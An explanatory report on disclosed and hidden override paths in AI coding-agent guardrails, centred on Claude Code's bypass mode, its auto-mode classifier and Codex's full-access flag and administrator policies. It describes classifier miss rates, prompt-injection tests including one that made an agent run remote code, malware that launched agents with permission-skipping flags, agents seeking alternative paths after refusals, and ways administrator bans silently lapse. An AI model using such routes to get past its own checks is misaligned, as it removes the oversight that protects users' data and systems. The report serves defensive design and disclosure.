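# Disclosed and hidden override paths in AI agent guardrails

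## What an override path is and who can see it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that read files, run commands, send messages or spend money. A guardrail is a check outside the model's judgement that can stop, delay or limit what the agent does with those tools. Guardrails usually come with override paths, which are built-in ways to keep them from applying, such as a flag that an engineer types when starting the agent, a stored rule that approves a whole class of actions, an exemption for certain users, or a setting that only the maker knows about. A bug that lets an agent get past a check is not an override path, because nobody put it there for that purpose.

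An override path is disclosed if the people it affects can read that it exists and what it does. It is hidden if its maker built it in but left it out of everything those people can read. Engineers, vendors and regulators disagree on whether makers owe people that disclosure and whether each use of an override should also appear on screen and in a log.

### Between the request and the action

A language model cannot delete anything by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers that a Claude model emits a structured request, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. A guardrail acts between the request and the operation. The most familiar one is the approval prompt, which holds the request until a person approves it. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls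 this kind of rule a "prescript", something a person must do before getting access, which gives someone an occasion to judge whether the access is necessary. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not require a particular way of asking.

Anthropic publishes the six steps that its coding agent, Claude Code, uses to check a tool call. The program first runs any hooks, which are small programs the operator has written to inspect calls and can refuse them. It then applies deny rules, followed by ask rules, which send the call on for confirmation. The fourth step is the permission mode, a setting that decides which actions the agent may take without asking. The fifth is allow rules, stored instructions that approve a class of actions in advance. Only a call that these steps leave undecided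 reaches the sixth, a function in the surrounding application that can ask a person or apply the developer's own test.

The override paths enter at the fourth and fifth steps. A permissive mode or a broad allow rule approves the call before the sixth step, so a developer's safety check at that step never runs. Anthropic warns developers that such checks are "silently bypassed". Hooks and deny rules come before the mode, so they can still block the call.

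### Why makers build a way around

Some overrides exist because guardrails raise false alarms. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic provides settings where an organisation can list the code repositories and domains it trusts, so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work. Other overrides exist so that agents can run unattended. Users can't leave a long task running if they have to approve every file change and command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that some developers skip permission checks altogether.

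Testing is a third reason to build an override path. Chip designers have long included "chicken bits", undocumented switches that disable security features. According to MITRE's *CWE-1242*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, these switches help engineers isolate faulty components and get the control they need for debugging. Emergencies are another reason. Smith (2012), reviewing classic security principles, gives the example of a shop's back door, which stays locked against thieves but has a panic lock that lets people inside get out in a fire. Hospitals similarly use break-glass access, which overrides the normal restrictions on patient records and leaves a record for later review.

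For coding agents, the best-measured reason is fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so that figure alone proves little. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with the text of a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing prompts with its classifier, and the testers were not working on their own code, where they might have taken more care.

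Independent studies support this. In a small study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports on agents and files and found that 80 involved automatic approval. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompts gave the user too little information to make a decision. A user who sees only a script's name cannot tell what it will do to the disk. The alternatives are not obviously better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they cannot inspect.

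### Documented, visible, recorded

Calling an override "transparent" can mean that it is documented, visible or recorded. An override path is documented if the people it affects can read, before anything happens, that it exists and what it switches off. A particular use of the path is visible if something in front of the user shows, while it is going on, that the check is off. That use is recorded if someone can find out afterwards whether a given action ran without the check. In practice, an override may have some of these properties and not others. A silent override is one whose use leaves no visible sign and no record, even if the path is fully documented.

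A single product can disclose some override paths more clearly than others. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's status bar shows the active permission mode throughout a terminal session, including bypass mode, which turns off nearly all approval prompts and safety checks. Allow rules have no such constant indicator. After the user clicks "always allow" once, later actions of the same class go ahead without a prompt, which is why *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes these choices as silently widening what the user trusts. Developers who build their own applications on Claude Code get partial warning. In two configurations, the TypeScript version of the toolkit emits a single warning that the developer's final check will not run for certain calls, but it cannot detect allow rules that come from settings files.

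A log entry showing that a command ran does not record the override, because the entry looks the same whether or not a person approved the command. The Model Context Protocol's specification recommends logging tool use for audit, but the software company TinyFish points out that the protocol has no standard field for the authority behind a call or for a reference to an approval. Records can also be false. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted the value of recording break-ins that a system could not prevent, since an intruder who could change the data might also change the record. Smith notes that logging has nevertheless become an essential feature of secure systems.

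Whether an override path is hidden depends on the observer. The user gives the agent its task and may or may not be watching the screen. The administrator sets policy for an organisation's machines. The agent works from the text in its context, which may or may not include the state of the guardrail. A downstream reader, such as an auditor or a colleague in another department, relies on a log or report without having run the system that produced it. A regulator can demand documents but needs some idea of which ones to request, and the public sees only what the maker publishes. A path can therefore be disclosed to administrators but hidden from users, so describing it as "documented" is incomplete without saying for whom.

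### An agent about to delete a directory

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free some disk space, and the model requests a command that deletes a directory of old data. This is plausible, since Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes the deletion of remote code branches. Normally the command would trigger a prompt, but this time it does not, because a colleague who wrote the start-up script months ago turned the check off.

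The table lists the eight combinations. We assume that any documentation is public, that any visible sign appears only on the user's screen, and that the agent's context contains nothing about the check. We also assume that the administrator and the downstream reader have the log and that the regulator can get it on request.

| State of the override | User | Administrator and downstream reader | Regulator | Agent and public |
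|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented, visible, recorded | Sees that the check is off and can stop the run | Can establish later that the deletion ran unchecked | Can request the log and interpret it | Can learn that the path exists, not that this run used it |
| Documented, visible, not recorded | Sees that the check is off and can stop the run | Know that unchecked runs happen, cannot tell whether this was one | Depends on the user's memory | Can learn that the path exists |
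| Documented, recorded, not visible | Learns of it from the log, once the directory has gone | Can establish later that the deletion ran unchecked | Can request the log and interpret it | Can learn that the path exists |
| Documented only | Knows that it could happen, not that it is happening | Know that unchecked runs happen, cannot tell whether this was one | Knows that the log may be incomplete | Can learn that the path exists |
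| Visible and recorded, not documented | Sees a sign without an explanation | Find an entry without an explanation | Has little reason to ask | Nothing |
| Visible only | Sees a sign without an explanation | Nothing | Nothing, unless the user complains | Nothing |
| Recorded only | Nothing until someone opens the log | Find an entry without an explanation | Has little reason to ask | Nothing |
| None of the three | Finds a directory missing | Assume that the check ran | Assumes that the check ran | Nothing |

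An override leaves no evidence in either the "documented only" row or the last row, but the documentation changes what an administrator believes. If she has read about the override, she knows that unchecked deletions may have happened despite a clean log, and she can discount the log. Without the documentation, she trusts the log and may give the agent more access as a result.

The directory can be saved only if the override is visible and someone is at the screen to see it. Nobody is there during an overnight run, so people can rely only on the record afterward.

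### Open design, and what it leaves open

The standard argument for disclosure in security comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, states the second as follows: the system must not require secrecy, and an enemy must be able to steal it without causing trouble. Security then depends only on the key. Petitcolas concludes more generally that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and its owners should be able to replace them easily.

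Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computer systems as the principle of open design, one of eight in their 1975 paper. Outsiders can review a mechanism without weakening it if its strength doesn't depend on secrecy, and the design of a widely distributed system won't stay secret for long anyway. Smith counts open design among the five principles that still thrive. His example is the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher developed through a public process. The US National Security Agency, which long opposed open designs, now uses it for classified information. From the start, people used to military secrecy agreed that a mechanism should not depend on the enemy's ignorance, but some of them still wanted to hide the design because that makes an attack harder to carry out and easier to detect.

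The principle allows an override path to be public while the credential that opens it stays secret. A maker can publish that an emergency switch exists, what it disables and who may use it, and still guard the password or hardware key. Designers must assume that the adversary knows the system, but they do not have to publish it, so a hidden override protected by a strong key also satisfies the principle. The principle does not address whether anyone should see or log each use.

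The principle also depends on there being a key, and many overrides in coding agents have none. A launch flag works for anyone who can type the command, so publishing the flag reveals the only secret. Makers can set other conditions instead. Claude Code, for instance, ignores a request for bypass mode that comes from a project's own settings files.

MITRE's *CWE-912*, "Hidden Functionality", describes the opposite of open design in software. It covers functions that are absent from a product's documentation and specification and that its users and administrators cannot reach through any obvious interface. These include both deliberately malicious code and hard-coded accounts that reduce support costs. One listed case is a wireless access point whose manual listed a web page as the only way to configure it, while an undisclosed remote-login service ran by default.

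MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that maintains the catalogue, treats such functions as a weakness even when nobody meant harm, because each one adds something attackers could exploit. For chicken bits, it advises manufacturers to leave them out of released products or at least disable them there, to document every interface, and to require cryptographic authorisation for anything they do not want to expose. The category does not cover every problem with overrides, however, because a documented override that someone uses silently is not hidden functionality, and the definition leaves out downstream readers and the public.

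### The case for disclosure and the case for concealment

Those who favour disclosure argue that accountability depends on it, since the developer who lost a directory cannot hold anyone to account for an override she has never heard of. They also argue that people misjudge risk when they do not know how often a check is off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Anyone who assumed that a human reviews the agent's commands would be wrong about at least a quarter of those sessions, and could discover this only if the mode was documented and its use was counted. Finally, they argue that disclosure lets developers fix gaps. Because Anthropic documents that pre-approved calls skip the application's final check, a developer can move the check into a hook, which runs for those calls too.

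Defenders of concealment cite the same 25%. They argue that people will use an advertised override, and not only in the circumstances its maker had in mind. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Documented paths are heavily used, then, but not necessarily because they are documented; fatigue would explain much of the use. About 43% of active users of the command-line version have written allow rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice let almost any command through. This suggests that users who want fewer prompts will turn whatever feature is available into an override.

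Documentation can also reach readers the maker would rather not inform, such as attackers and the agents themselves, many of which have access to files and the web. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal, which makes a public description of the override more sensitive than it would be with a passive program.

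According to the same study, more transparency does not always make oversight easier, and this applies to signs and logs as well as manuals. People soon stop reading a warning that is always on the screen. A log of every automatic approval costs money to store and takes time to review, and the entry about the deleted directory may be one of thousands, most of them about harmless file reads. Complete logs can also expose staff to blame by naming the engineer beside every check she lifted under deadline pressure, and someone who expects blame for using an emergency path may hesitate in a real emergency.

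## Claude Code's documented bypass mode

Anthropic publishes the name of Claude Code's bypass mode, how to start it, which checks it removes and which it leaves in place. The November 2026 documentation also covers a newer override that removes one of the remaining checks. Anthropic has released usage figures for the mode and built a substitute for it, so this is a good case for testing whether disclosure helps.

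### Starting the mode

A user usually starts bypass mode by adding `--dangerously-skip-permissions` to the command that launches Claude Code. The flag `--permission-mode bypassPermissions` has the same effect without the word "dangerously", as does a line in the user's own settings file or in managed settings, which an organisation's administrator imposes and users cannot loosen. Claude Code now ignores such a line in a project's own files. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), a software vendor's guide with a dated list of changes, dates that restriction to 1 September 2026. Before then, a project downloaded from someone else could have contained a request for bypass mode.

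The first time a user starts an interactive session in bypass mode, Claude Code shows a warning dialog that requires them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. If they decline, the program exits. If they accept, it records the acceptance in their user settings and skips the dialog from then on, unless they delete the entry. An administrator can put the same entry in managed settings, so an employee may never see the warning. Scripted runs with nobody at the terminal also show no dialog, but Claude Code does not start a background session in bypass mode without a recorded acceptance.

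The dialog therefore gets consent once per account and does not warn anyone about a particular run. If the developer in the earlier example had accepted it a few months before on an unrelated project, the start-up script in which her colleague had turned the check off would start bypass mode on her machine without a prompt.

She would still have the status bar, which shows "bypass permissions on" while the mode is active. The double arrow beside those words also marks auto mode and the mode that accepts file edits, so she could not tell from the symbol alone that the checks are off.

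A user can enter bypass mode only if it was enabled at launch, before the agent had read any file or web page that might mislead it or the user. A related flag, `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, makes the mode available without activating it, and the user can then switch to it with a keyboard shortcut.

Making bypass mode available can also weaken Claude Code's plan mode, which users could easily miss. In plan mode, the agent researches a task and proposes changes, and the program normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. In an interactive terminal session where bypass mode is available, the program does not enforce that block. The model still has an instruction to plan without editing, but if it attempts an edit or a shell command anyway, most such actions run without a prompt. Anthropic documents this behavior, but the status bar still reads "plan mode on", which is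 apparently a stricter mode than bypass.

On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in bypass mode as root or through `sudo`, either of which would let it change anything on the machine. It skips this check inside a recognised sandbox. Anthropic tells people to use the mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent cannot damage the host system. The root check enforces only a small part of that advice, because the mode still starts under an ordinary user account on a laptop with no isolation.

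### What the flag leaves in place

In bypass mode, deny rules and hooks can still block a call, and explicit ask rules still produce a prompt. Tools designed to ask the user a question still do so. Allow rules have no effect because the mode already approves everything they would.

The most important remaining check applies to `rm` and `rmdir`, the two standard Unix deletion commands, when they target what Anthropic calls critical paths. These include the root of the file system, the directories directly beneath it, the user's home directory, and the agent's working directory and its parents. No allow rule can approve such a deletion, and by default Claude Code still prompts the user in bypass mode. In the earlier example, a directory of old data at `/data` would count as critical because it is directly beneath the root. If the same data were in a subfolder of the project, the agent in bypass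 mode would delete it without a prompt.

People use bypass mode for unattended work, but a prompt stops the run until somebody comes back. In autumn 2026, Anthropic made changes in stages that let the run continue while keeping the check. According to Morph, the prompt has had a two-minute time limit since 23 September. If nobody answers in that time, Claude Code denies the command and gives the agent a hint on how to rewrite it. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further critical deletions immediately. In the desktop application and the VS Code editor, Anthropic replaced the wait with an immediate denial, according to its release notes of 22 October.

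Anthropic acknowledges that the check misses some commands and that other programs can delete critical paths too. It points users to sandboxing for a limit that doesn't depend on recognising the command. In a sandbox, the operating system decides which files the agent's commands can write to. Morph's list includes fixes in September, October and November for dangerous deletions that had run in bypass mode without a permission prompt.

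The set of checks that the flag skips has also both grown and shrunk. In spring 2026 Anthropic extended the flag to skip prompts for writes to protected folders, which hold files such as a project's version history and the agent's own configuration. Morph reports that on 16 November some tool calls began to require approval again even in bypass mode, and that these calls are now denied in runs where nobody can respond. An unedited start-up script from April 2026 would therefore have had different effects in April, May and late November. Someone who read the documentation only once may be wrong about what the flag skips today.

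### A second override for destructive deletions

Version 2.1.311 let users remove the deletion prompt as well. Morph's dates for neighbouring versions place its release between 22 October and 6 November 2026. Users remove the prompt by setting the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` before launching the program. A command that erases the user's home directory can then run in bypass mode without a prompt. Anthropic tells users to set the variable only in an isolated environment that contains nothing they need to keep.

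The variable also turns off the prompt for commands that Claude Code cannot fully parse. In ordinary bypass mode, Claude Code prompts for these because the unparsed part might contain a dangerous deletion. A user who sets the variable to stop prompts about one known deletion therefore lets through a wider class of commands.

Anthropic made this override harder to turn on than the first. Claude Code reads the variable only from the environment in which it starts, not from settings files. The variable has no effect in plan mode, in the desktop application or in the VS Code chat panel. It also has no effect if a deny or ask rule covers shell commands, file edits or file reads, if another program handles permission prompts, or if Claude Code cannot read the organisation's managed settings. In most of these cases, the prompt stays on because someone has shown that they want a check or Claude Code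 cannot rule that out. The variable also does nothing in a copy of Claude Code that another session launched, although Anthropic warns users not to treat this limit as a security boundary.

When the variable is present, Claude Code normally prints a line at startup. If the override is working, the line states that the variable "is set, so dangerous rm commands can run without a prompt". Otherwise, it reads that the variable has no effect in this session, or no effect while the program cannot read the Windows registry. Anthropic advises people who see the line but didn't set the variable to find where it is set and remove it. The once-only dialog doesn't help a developer who inherits a colleague's configuration, but she would see this line each time she launched the program in a terminal.

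Some users never see the startup notice. In a scripted run, it goes to the error output, a separate text channel that may go unread. In an application built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, its toolkit for developers, the notice does not appear unless the developer has requested that channel. Without it, users see no sign at startup of the documented override, and the deletions can still run. Anthropic therefore warns that a missing notice does not prove that the prompt is on.

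### How much people use it

Anthropic's usage figures for around June 2026 have three different denominators. The 25% is the share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, the 62% is a share of users, and the 97% is a share of prompts. None of these is the share of people who use bypass mode. A minority of heavy users could account for most of the 25%, and the 62% includes both users who set a flag that removes nearly every check and users who clicked to approve one class of command.

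The 25% may understate how often agents run unchecked, because it leaves out scripted runs, whose operators have the most reason to avoid prompts, and sessions in which the user switches to bypass mode after launch. The 97% comes only from sessions in which prompts still appear, so it leaves out the users who dislike prompts most and have already found ways to avoid them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026. Anthropic does not explain the increase, which could reflect growing habit, better-behaved models or a change in the sample. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's account of an earlier Anthropic usage study, reports that new users fully auto-approved about 20% of their sessions and gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience. The 20% and the 25% do not form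 a trend, because sessions can also be auto-approved without bypass mode.

Other figures in the August announcement help explain the behaviour. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Evidently, users often refuse when they see a whole course of action rather than a single command. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command outright.

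All these figures predate auto mode becoming the default, which probably changed them. The share of sessions that start in bypass mode may well have fallen since. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, and by late September it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. People who had already chosen another default kept it, although Claude Code may show them a one-time prompt asking whether to switch.

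### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, describing it as a middle ground between approving every file write and running with the "dangerously" flag. Its engineers said auto mode was meant to replace the flag without bringing back the interruptions.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules, except allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. It then approves read-only actions and most edits inside the project. Most other actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier. The classifier's fast first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons through the same material before deciding.

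The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages because an attacker might have planted instructions there. Without this information, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or made up the name.

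The classifier must then determine whether the user authorised the action. A message that names the action and its target can authorise it, but a general request to clean up old branches does not cover a mass deletion. Users can also state limits, such as not pushing code to a shared repository. The classifier rereads these limits from the conversation at each check, so it loses them if the program shortens the conversation and drops the message that states them. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

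When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Many sessions now send actions to Anthropic's servers for review. If the server reviews a session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies that action. The default block list includes any attempt by the agent to launch another agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

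### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command and gave auto mode the same commands. The testers blocked 143 of them, and auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

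| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human review would have added very little to auto mode here. If either the testers or auto mode could veto a command, the number blocked would rise from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six, so some commands apparently look harmless to both.

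Anthropic conducted this study of its own product. Having nothing of their own at stake may have made the testers careless, but knowing that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, may have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

The design may also have favoured the classifier. A classifier that checks whether the user authorised an action should do well against a plainly dangerous command unrelated to the task, but agents' real mistakes tend to be closer to what the user wanted. The experiment also counted only missed dangers, so a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. A full comparison would also count how often the testers and the classifier blocked harmless work.

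The experiment compares auto mode with manual prompts but does not include bypass mode, which would have blocked none of the 1,053 commands except any caught by the remaining checks. The testers' level of care therefore affects auto mode's advantage over manual review but not its advantage over bypass mode. A developer who reads every command on her own production system might do much better than 13.6%.

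The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reached a similar view when the results appeared. He accepted that constant approval requests do not make behaviour safe, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

### Error rates on other tests

Anthropic's first published miss rate was higher, at 17%. It came from a March 2026 test of the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

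The same tests show that Anthropic accepted a higher miss rate to reduce interruptions. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. Adding the second stage cut those false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people using the "dangerously" flag and arguably a step back for people who carefully review each action.

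The March figure of 17% and the August figure of 11% come from different sets of commands, so they do not by themselves show improvement. Tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provide better evidence. Anthropic engaged Apollo to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Anthropic cautions that the 7% applies to deliberately hostile cases and does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use.

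Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. In bypass mode, the average success rate against the same generation of models was 0.09%. Because the models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier, the test gives little idea of how much protection the classifier adds.

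Morph reports that in a later outside test, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got an auto-mode session to run code from a remote server in up to 80% of attempts, with five runs for each variant of the attack. Anthropic closed his report, replying that auto mode exists for convenience and that its classifier cannot guarantee security. Five runs per variant are too few to establish a precise rate, but they show that the earlier score of zero does not hold for every attack.

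Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that allow such analysis. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. These sessions are closer to actual work than the experiment is, but users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the safety system may flag the two modes at different rates. Anthropic gave no corresponding figure for bypass mode.

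Independent measurement is difficult because Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code. *Ajar* (2026), which compares several defences for agents, had to test auto mode inside Claude Code and could score it only on the calls that Claude issued. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites another benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. That fits the weakness Anthropic described in March, since ambiguous instructions are the easiest to mistake for consent.

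### Does the loud name deter anyone?

The name `--dangerously-skip-permissions` is obviously meant to make people hesitate. In a 2025 piece about three side projects that Claude Code had carried out for him in the background, Willison told readers never to use the flag, saying that there was a reason for its "scary name". Others who understand the risk use it anyway. A forum post titled *--dangerously-skip-permissions* complains that people who work on AI safety often let coding agents run with no restrictions. One excuse it considers is that no catastrophic accident has happened yet.

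Research on older warnings gives some reason to expect this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises studies in which few people paid attention to permission screens when installing software, and people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs without weighing them. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time. The research on older warnings also found that a warning's design strongly affects whether it works, so the failure of many warnings does not prove that this one fails.

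The 25% figure does not settle the question either. It shows that the name does not keep use rare, but the share might have been higher with a neutral name. Finding out would require comparing the two names.

The flag's name can deter only people who see it, and once an engineer has put the flag in a script, her colleagues can run the script without seeing the name. Attackers can also use the flag. In August 2025, security researchers reported that malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, had run coding agents on victims' machines with the agents' documented permission-skipping flags. The case supports the concern that documenting such flags also informs attackers, although hiding them would have offered limited protection.

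The flag's name has uses besides deterrence. An administrator can search an organisation's scripts for it, and the developer who lost her directory could find the line responsible. The classifier's block list also refers to the flag by name. Any equally distinctive, documented name would provide these benefits, even without the word "dangerously".

Supporters of disclosure can reply that deterrence was never the main benefit, because the documented flag let Anthropic see how many users wanted to escape the prompts and build something safer for them. Anthropic did measure use of the mode and design auto mode as a replacement. According to Anthropic, one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping checks entirely. But the count relied on usage data, which a maker can also collect on a hidden setting. Disclosure let Anthropic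 publish the number without revealing a secret, and let outsiders see what it referred to and argue about it.

Auto mode has not made bypass mode obsolete. Anthropic kept the bypass flag, and less than three months after it began making auto mode the default, it added the variable that removes the deletion prompt. Bypass mode is also easier for an outsider to understand. A user can read the short list of remaining checks and assume that everything else will run. In auto mode, she can read the classifier's rules but cannot be sure how it will apply them to her next command.

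## Administrator limits in Codex and Claude Code

In the cases so far, the developer decides whether to run the agent unchecked, but an employer can take that decision away. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both let an administrator forbid an override or leave it available but off by default. If an administrator forbids a documented override, developers who rely on it need to know that it no longer works, and preferably who removed it.

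### Codex's full-access flag

Codex has two guardrails, a sandbox and an approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. By default, the sandbox lets commands on a developer's machine write only to the project folder, called the workspace, and blocks network access. Codex edits files and runs commands within those limits without asking, but asks before going beyond them.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* documents a flag that removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, and labels it "not recommended". Someone who only wants to stop the prompts can use `--ask-for-approval never`, which keeps the sandbox. Although its name doesn't suggest it, full access also changes Codex's default web search from an index of pages that OpenAI maintains to the live web, which gives attackers more chances to plant instructions.

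The flag has a short alias, `--yolo`, so a developer can use it without seeing the warning word "dangerously". An administrator who searches start-up scripts only for the long name will miss the alias, but OpenAI documents it, so administrators can search for both.

### Requirements and managed defaults

OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as it stood in May 2026, describes two kinds of administrator control in Codex. Requirements are constraints that users cannot override. Managed defaults take precedence over a user's own configuration at launch, but the user can change them during the session, and Codex restores them the next time it starts. Setting the sandbox only as a managed default therefore makes full access less convenient but does not forbid it.

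If a user's configuration conflicts with a requirement, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the user. OpenAI's sample policy blocks `--yolo` with two lines. One permits only approval policies that still include approval prompts, and the other permits only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes. The administrator needs both lines because Codex does not restrict settings that the policy omits.

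Some requirements remove full access as a side effect. If an administrator forbids Codex to read certain files, such as those that hold passwords, Codex also limits the user to the two restricted sandbox modes, because it could not otherwise enforce the ban. Administrators can also add rules that forbid particular commands or require a prompt before they run, but they can't use these rules to approve commands on the user's behalf. When several rules match a command, the most restrictive one applies.

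Administrators can set different requirements for different groups of staff, but if a user belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the first matching rule. If that rule restricts only the sandbox and the second restricts approvals, the user can turn off approvals, even though both rules look correct in the console.

### Turning off bypass mode in Claude Code

Claude Code has a setting that disables bypass mode, `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode`. According to Anthropic's *settings reference*, Claude Code rejects the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag while the setting is on. It also ignores requests for bypass mode in the definitions of subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Before version 2.1.223, it accepted those requests, so part of a session could run in bypass mode even with the setting on.

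The ban doesn't affect allow rules, so it would change little for a user who has allowed every shell command. The sample policy in Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* pairs the ban with `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore users' own permission rules and hide the "always allow" choices in prompts.

Another setting removes auto mode. If an administrator removes bypass mode, personal allow rules and auto mode, staff see prompts for most actions. This arrangement depends on staff reading those prompts more carefully than the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, even though it looks like the strictest option.

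### Which policy applies

Claude Code can receive managed settings from four places, which it checks in this order:

1. remote settings, from Anthropic's administration console or the organisation's own gateway;
2. policies that device-management software or the operating system imposes;
3. a managed settings file on the machine;
4. a part of the Windows registry that the user can edit, which normally counts only if the other three contain no policy.

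By default, Claude Code uses the first source that contains any policy and ignores the others, except for a few settings. It shows no warning about the sources it skips.

This can undo a restriction by accident. Suppose the IT department puts a file on every laptop that disables bypass mode. Months later, a colleague opens the console and sets a default model for the company. The console now contains a policy, so Claude Code stops using most of the file. The ban on bypass mode is not among the exceptions Anthropic lists, so developers can use bypass mode again, and no message appears.

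The `/status` command would reveal the problem, because it lists the managed source in use and, since version 2.1.242, any sources that Claude Code skipped. But someone has to think to run it, and a developer who has just regained bypass mode has little reason to report it. Since the same version, administrators can also make Claude Code merge the sources, in which case the strictest ban applies. Codex merges its layers by default. Each field takes its value from the highest layer that sets it, so the same mistake would leave Codex's sandbox restriction in force.

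Remote policies can also fail to download. If this happens and Codex has no valid stored copy, it continues without the cloud requirements, and OpenAI does not mention a warning. Claude Code also continues, using its last stored copy if it has one. It warns the user in interactive sessions, and administrators can make it exit instead of continuing. Anthropic can also require an organisation's settings before a session starts, but doesn't always. A policy file on each machine is a useful backup in both products, since it still applies when no remote policy does.

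These limits mainly stop users who would bypass guardrails out of convenience or habit. Anthropic calls remote settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and acknowledges that users can get around them without administrator rights on unmanaged devices. It recommends managed devices, where the operating system can protect the policy from editing.

### A developer asks for full access

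The developer who needs disk space wants the agent to clear old data overnight without stopping to ask, but her employer's policy forbids full access in both Codex and Claude Code.

She first types `codex --yolo`. The policy forbids both skipping approvals and disabling the sandbox, so Codex starts with permitted values and notifies her. OpenAI does not specify which permitted values it picks. If they are `workspace-write` and approval on request, the agent can still delete old data in a subfolder of the project without a prompt, because the subfolder is inside the workspace. It has to ask before deleting a directory at `/data`, which is outside the workspace, and since nobody is there to answer, the job is unfinished in the morning. The stricter `untrusted` approval policy lets only known-safe read operations run automatically, so Codex would ask about both deletions. The ban on full access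 therefore restores the ordinary limits but does not ensure that a person reviews every deletion.

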